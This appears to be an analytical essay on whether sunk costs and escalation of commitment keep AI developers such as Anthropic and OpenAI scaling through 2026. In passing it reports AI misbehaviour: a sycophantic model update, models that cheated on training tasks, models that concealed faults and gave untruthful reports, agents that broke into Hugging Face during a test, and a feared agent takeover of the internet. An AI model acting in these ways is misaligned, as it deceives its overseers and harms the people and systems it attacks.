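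The 14-day wait comes closest to limiting the scaling strategy because it applies to every frontier model. But it restricts only what Anthropic does with a finished model, so the company can still make the next one as large as it likes. The industry-wide build-out also continued. Amodei asked for laws that would block models beyond certain abilities unless safety had improved to match, but in November 2026 that was still a proposal.

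A long enough delay would amount to giving up the scaling strategy, though there is no exact point at which this happens. Six weeks is too short, but a developer that postponed its next model for two years would have stopped scaling, whatever it called the decision. Outsiders would get an earlier sign if a developer stopped signing new contracts for computing capacity, and Anthropic, as a listed company, now has to publish its commitments regularly.

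## Arguments about the level at which pressure to continue decides the outcome

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic cancelled or delayed single models and interrupted RL for days or weeks, but neither stopped scaling. Several explanations fit that record. Pressure to continue may decide whether a company keeps its scaling strategy, which neither has tried to give up. It may decide whether a company releases a single model, in launches that went ahead despite doubts and so never made the news. It may decide whether a company keeps its training approach, which both repaired and resumed. Or the companies may have had reasons that would also have persuaded a newcomer with no past investment, such as rivals who would not stop or a sincere belief that the benefits outweigh the risks.

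More than one of these could be true of the same company, partly because different people decide at each level.

### Who decides

| What would stop | Who usually decides | Who else has power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The research team and its managers | Safety staff, if the company gives them a veto |
| One model | The chief executive and senior managers | Governments, which can order a withdrawal |
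| The training approach | The chief scientist and heads of research | The chief executive, who decides how many staff work on alternatives |
| The scaling strategy | The chief executive and the board | Suppliers and lenders, through their contracts |
| The industry's build-out | Nobody alone | Governments and investors |

If executives behave like Staw's students, a company is most likely to escalate its commitment where the people who made the original choice are still in charge. Researchers who doubt one model can move on to the next, but Anthropic's seven founders chose its scaling strategy and still run the company.

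Anthropic does have people with less at stake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to thezvi. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects. Its directors could therefore properly choose a halt that loses money if it prevents enough harm to others.

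Lenders gain influence when a borrower struggles to pay, though they don't vote on training runs. Anthropic warned that slower growth could increase the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Lenders may push for or against continuing. One whose loan falls due next year might welcome a halt that saves cash, while a chip supplier that expects years of growing orders would not.

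Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 at a few minutes' notice, but that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a general slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The government would also share the cost of a general halt. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth depends on those shares.

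### The case for the scaling strategy

Those who think pressure to continue decides the outcome at the level of the scaling strategy can argue that developers readily withdraw single models because they lose little by doing so, and keep scaling because so much money depends on it. If ending scaling is the only step that would greatly reduce the danger, then past commitments prevent that step.

Dropping a model can be expensive, especially one far ahead of its predecessor. But even if a withdrawal cost Anthropic a whole quarter's revenue, about $17 billion, that would be only 4 per cent of the $437 billion it owes under its cloud minimums and Broadcom leases.

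The claim that these contracts keep Anthropic scaling is weaker, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it scales. But the contracts can still influence the decision by making the next training run look nearly free and by biasing the forecasts of the people who signed them.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), makes a similar point about Amodei's belief that careful developers can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example to its rivals. But a motive for holding a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, or that the motive produced it. By his own account, Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016 and had settled on this view before he helped found Anthropic. So the contracts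 can't have created the belief, though they could make it harder to give up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives evidence that only a long halt would matter. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development and has modelled how research speeds up as AI does more of it. In this model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would do more, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks if developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

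In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) is more optimistic about shorter delays. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland's figures are uncertain and come from a group that already favours a pause. But if they are even roughly right, occasional six-week delays to single runs would not add up to a year.

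The argument also assumes that the company's own interests favour an end to scaling and that it scales anyway, which nobody has established. Unless both are true, pressure at this level doesn't decide the outcome. Amodei doesn't believe that the company's interests favour stopping. The size of the commitments shows how strong the pressure could become, but Anthropic has not yet faced a decision that required it to resist that pressure.

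### The case for the single model

Pressure to continue may instead decide the outcome for individual models, which have launch dates and teams whose reputations depend on them. The completion effect that Conlon and Garland found would add to that pressure late in training. On this view, developers increase their commitment one launch at a time, and the scaling strategy continues because no single run seems like the right one to abandon.

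OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 fits this account, since the company released it despite some testers' doubts. GPT-6 Astra may fit too. Days after OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached its Critical threshold, Altman made clear that he still intended to push for an early release, according to thezvi, and the model came out in September. But OpenAI restricted access to Astra and strengthened its precautions before the release, so it may have gone ahead because it had fixed enough of the problem.

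The best evidence against the account is GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that OpenAI cancelled just before its annual developer conference. Defenders can reply that OpenAI had just launched two other models, so it still had something new to show. They can also point out that cancellations make news, while objections to launches that went ahead usually stay private. One prominent cancellation is therefore weak evidence of how often doubts are overruled.

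The account also assumes that the people who decide on a launch feel responsible for the model. Senior managers usually decide, and they are responsible for many models, so they may care less about any one model than its team does. But they often chose the launch date and announced it to customers. OpenAI's proposal to give several managers a veto over training runs would help only if some of them had no part in planning the run.

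A final objection is that mistakes about single models matter less, because a developer can withdraw a model that it should not have released. Withdrawal works for flattery or bad coding advice, but some harm happens too fast for it to help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any release. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a team that keeps a faulty model running for one more week to finish a run could do more harm than a year of ordinary scaling.

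### The case for the training approach

A developer that gave up RL on long tasks could keep its chips, its contracts and most of its staff, but it would lose know-how and probably its lead over rivals.

Effort can be sunk as well as money, so there can be a sunk cost here even though little capital is involved. Researchers who have spent years learning to design tasks and rewards might have little use for much of this skill under another method, so its salvage value would be low. Still, a company has good reason to keep using a skill that makes its next model cheaper. It makes a mistake only if it values the skill for the effort it took to acquire.

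The same caution applies to the lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and would need nine months to master a safer method. If the rivals continued at their usual pace, switching would leave it six months behind, and the lost sales would be a forward-looking cost. If someone instead published the method in a form that took only one month to master, the developer could switch and keep most of its lead. Attachment to the old approach would then be a much more likely explanation for refusing to switch.

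Another premise is that developers repair each model's faults without asking whether the method causes them. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, quoted by thezvi, criticises building a dataset to remove whichever kind of cheating was most common in the latest run. He accepts that this helps a company ship a model next month, but says it has kept models "temporarily roughly usable" while the underlying problems grow. He wanted OpenAI to study, for example, whether removing every known way of cheating from the training tasks would produce a model that did not cheat at all. As far as he knew, about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on more general alignment and control projects like this.

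OpenAI's figures on concealment in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggest that repairs to single models can work. Anthropic has also moved RL staff to safety work since Shavit wrote, which a company that put protecting its know-how above everything else would be unlikely to do. But those staff now work on making the existing approach safer, and Anthropic has not announced any search for a replacement for it.

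#### Does dropping a model put off the larger question?

If developers are reluctant to question their approach, they could use withdrawals to avoid doing so. A company that drops a faulty model looks responsible, and its critics may then stop asking whether the next model will have the same fault. Outsiders also notice releases more than research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's September essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would look cautious while its training continued unchanged.

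OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 partly fits the claim. It restarted RL three days after confirming that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but the repairs it described concerned sandboxes and internet access. Tighter security may stop a model from acting where it shouldn't, but it doesn't make its reports more truthful, and untruthful reports were one reason for the cancellation.

However, OpenAI had already paused RL eight days before it confirmed the cancellation, so cancelling the model was not a substitute for pausing the approach. It is also doubtful that withdrawals satisfy critics. In August, around the time that OpenAI was restricting Astra, Senator Sanders demanded a halt to all AI development. Cancelling a finished model is also an expensive way to gain a little goodwill, and it draws attention to the fault.

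People have raised the same suspicion about Anthropic's delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend its compute on later training anyway. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, someone inside would expose a sham. That is some protection against an outright lie, but employees would have no sham to expose if the delay were real and the company kept its method unchanged.

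The record therefore shows that developers kept their training approach after dropping models. It does not show that they dropped the models in order to keep the approach, or that anyone would have abandoned it if the models had stayed in use. Support for these claims would require evidence that demands for change fell after a withdrawal, or that managers used the withdrawal to close an internal inquiry into the approach.

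### Rivals who would not stop

A company might also continue because stopping alone would achieve nothing. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

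Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, emphasises that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. He reports one estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Anthropic's employees evidently felt able to speak out despite the company's huge contracts. But the company attracts people who worry about safety, and they risked little by signing because their chief executive had signed too.

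The signatories describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. Fudan University summarises a similar argument from a laboratory's report, that a developer which paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. If that is right, a developer that continues is not escalating its commitment because of sunk costs, since a newcomer in charge would also continue.

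The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects this description in a comment that thezvi reprints. He thinks the danger is now so great that it is irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier developer, and that one developer stopping makes it easier for others to stop.

Another comment under StanislavKrym's post helps to show what the two sides disagree about. In it, RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 per cent if Anthropic leaves it to others. If Anthropic stopped and nobody followed, the chance would therefore fall by 20 points. But suppose that a joint stop would raise the chance to 95 per cent, and that the others would join with probability q. The chance of a good outcome if Anthropic stopped would then be 60 + 35q per cent, which exceeds 80 when q is more than about 0.57.

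If Anthropic's participation is worth only 5 points rather than 20, so that continuing gives a 65 per cent chance, it should stop if the others have more than a one-in-seven chance of following. The decision therefore depends on how likely rivals are to follow, which Anthropic's staff have not tested, and on how much better Anthropic is than its rivals, which they have an obvious reason to overestimate.

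Competition also can't explain everything a company does. It gives a reason to keep up with rivals, but not to pull further ahead of them unless the lead itself is valuable. Amodei says it is, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind still has some of this influence. Mowshowitz takes these concessions as a reason for Anthropic to accept second place.

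### Amodei's case against a full stop

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." If this is his real assessment, Anthropic is following the economists' rule, and any mistake is in the estimates.

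Lifland disagrees mainly about China. He thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that the United States is serious, and that the two countries should then negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that it may be best to begin with domestic regulation. Under a national rule, a company that stopped would no longer have to fear being overtaken by American rivals, only by foreign ones.

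The prospects for an agreement with China looked mixed. Chinese state media called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, according to Alberto. By November, however, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If safety work needs many years, as Lifland believes, the American lead is too short even on Amodei's estimate, and a treaty is necessary. Even if one or two years were enough, the lead would cover only part of that time.

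Amodei's second reason is AI's benefits, which matter to him partly because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. A five-year pause would leave some people without treatments that AI could have provided. But it would only delay most of AI's benefits, whereas a catastrophe could destroy them for good. Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that warns against building superintelligence, compares AI to a bridge that the authorities would close at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large.

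Whether AI can be built safely matters most, because Amodei's promise to stop depends on it. He has not said what evidence would change his mind, so nobody can tell whether he has kept the promise. He can reply that no single test could settle the question, and that Anthropic has already given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes accepts short-term losses to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

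Sincerity doesn't rule out escalation, either. Arkes and Blumer's students presumably meant the forecasts they gave. If Anthropic's commitments had raised its estimate of the chance that AI can be safe, Amodei would honestly believe the higher estimate. One way to check is to ask informed people who have no stake in the company, but they disagreed with each other. Lifland wanted a pause, while thezvi, a frequent critic of the leading developers, wrote in August that he did not think a full pause was warranted yet, though he was much less confident of this than two weeks before. So a person can reach Amodei's conclusion without having Anthropic's commitments.

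### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about cases that someone could observe.

| What happens | Scaling commitments decide | Attachment to one model decides | Attachment to the approach decides | Rivals or sincere beliefs decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers see the same bad evidence, but one has few fixed contracts | That one stops scaling sooner | Both act alike | Both act alike | Both act alike if their rivals and beliefs are alike |
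| Testers find the same fault early in one run and just before another model's launch | The timing matters little | The late model goes ahead more often | The timing matters little | The late model goes ahead only if finishing is worth the risk |
| Someone publishes a safer method that uses the same chips | Developers adopt it | Developers adopt it for the next model | Developers put it off | Developers adopt it if it doesn't slow them down |
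| A law slows every developer equally | Those with the largest contracts resist most | Developers hurry to launch before it takes effect | Developers ask for exemptions for their methods | Those who blamed rivals accept it |

The effect of contracts is hard to measure by comparing companies. Those that believe most strongly in scaling sign the largest contracts, so they would stop later even if the contracts had no effect. A company with few commitments is also likely to be smaller and further behind.

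Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of this. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, before it signed its largest contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April, so the signed contracts can't have caused the change. Negotiations may already have begun, however. Anthropic then paused more often after its commitments multiplied than before. This counts against the simple claim that contracts prevent halts, but the evidence of danger was also growing, and all the pauses were short.

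Commitments signed during a pause can also be evidence of escalation. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX more than doubled in size between May and October, which includes the weeks when Anthropic suspended its riskier RL environments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the agreement will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. If Anthropic could leave the whole deal at 90 days' notice, as it can most of the earlier part, leaving would cost only about $9 billion. New minimum payments that it can't cancel would be stronger evidence, especially if they were for more capacity than it needed to sell existing models. Even those would show escalation only if executives doubted the strategy when they signed, and Amodei says he doesn't.

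The kind of regulation a company supports may reveal more than its support for regulation in general. OpenAI wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but it gives nothing up by supporting them until someone writes them down. Lifland puts more hope than Amodei does in a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. A cap would prevent Anthropic from using much of its contracted capacity as planned, whereas under Amodei's rule a company that met the safety conditions could keep using all of its capacity. A company under pressure from its contracts should therefore oppose caps more strongly. But Amodei could also prefer his rule because it targets dangerous models directly, so his preference alone doesn't show that contracts influenced him. It would be stronger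 evidence if companies with few contracts supported caps and companies with many opposed them.

Embedded evaluators could test for attachment to a single model by recording, for every serious fault, how close the run was to completion and what the company did next. They could also stand in for the newcomer by each privately estimating, before a large run, the chance that the model would turn out safe and recommending whether to go ahead. If their estimates were regularly lower than those of the staff who planned the run, and both groups had the same information, the difference would measure how much past involvement was affecting the company's judgement.
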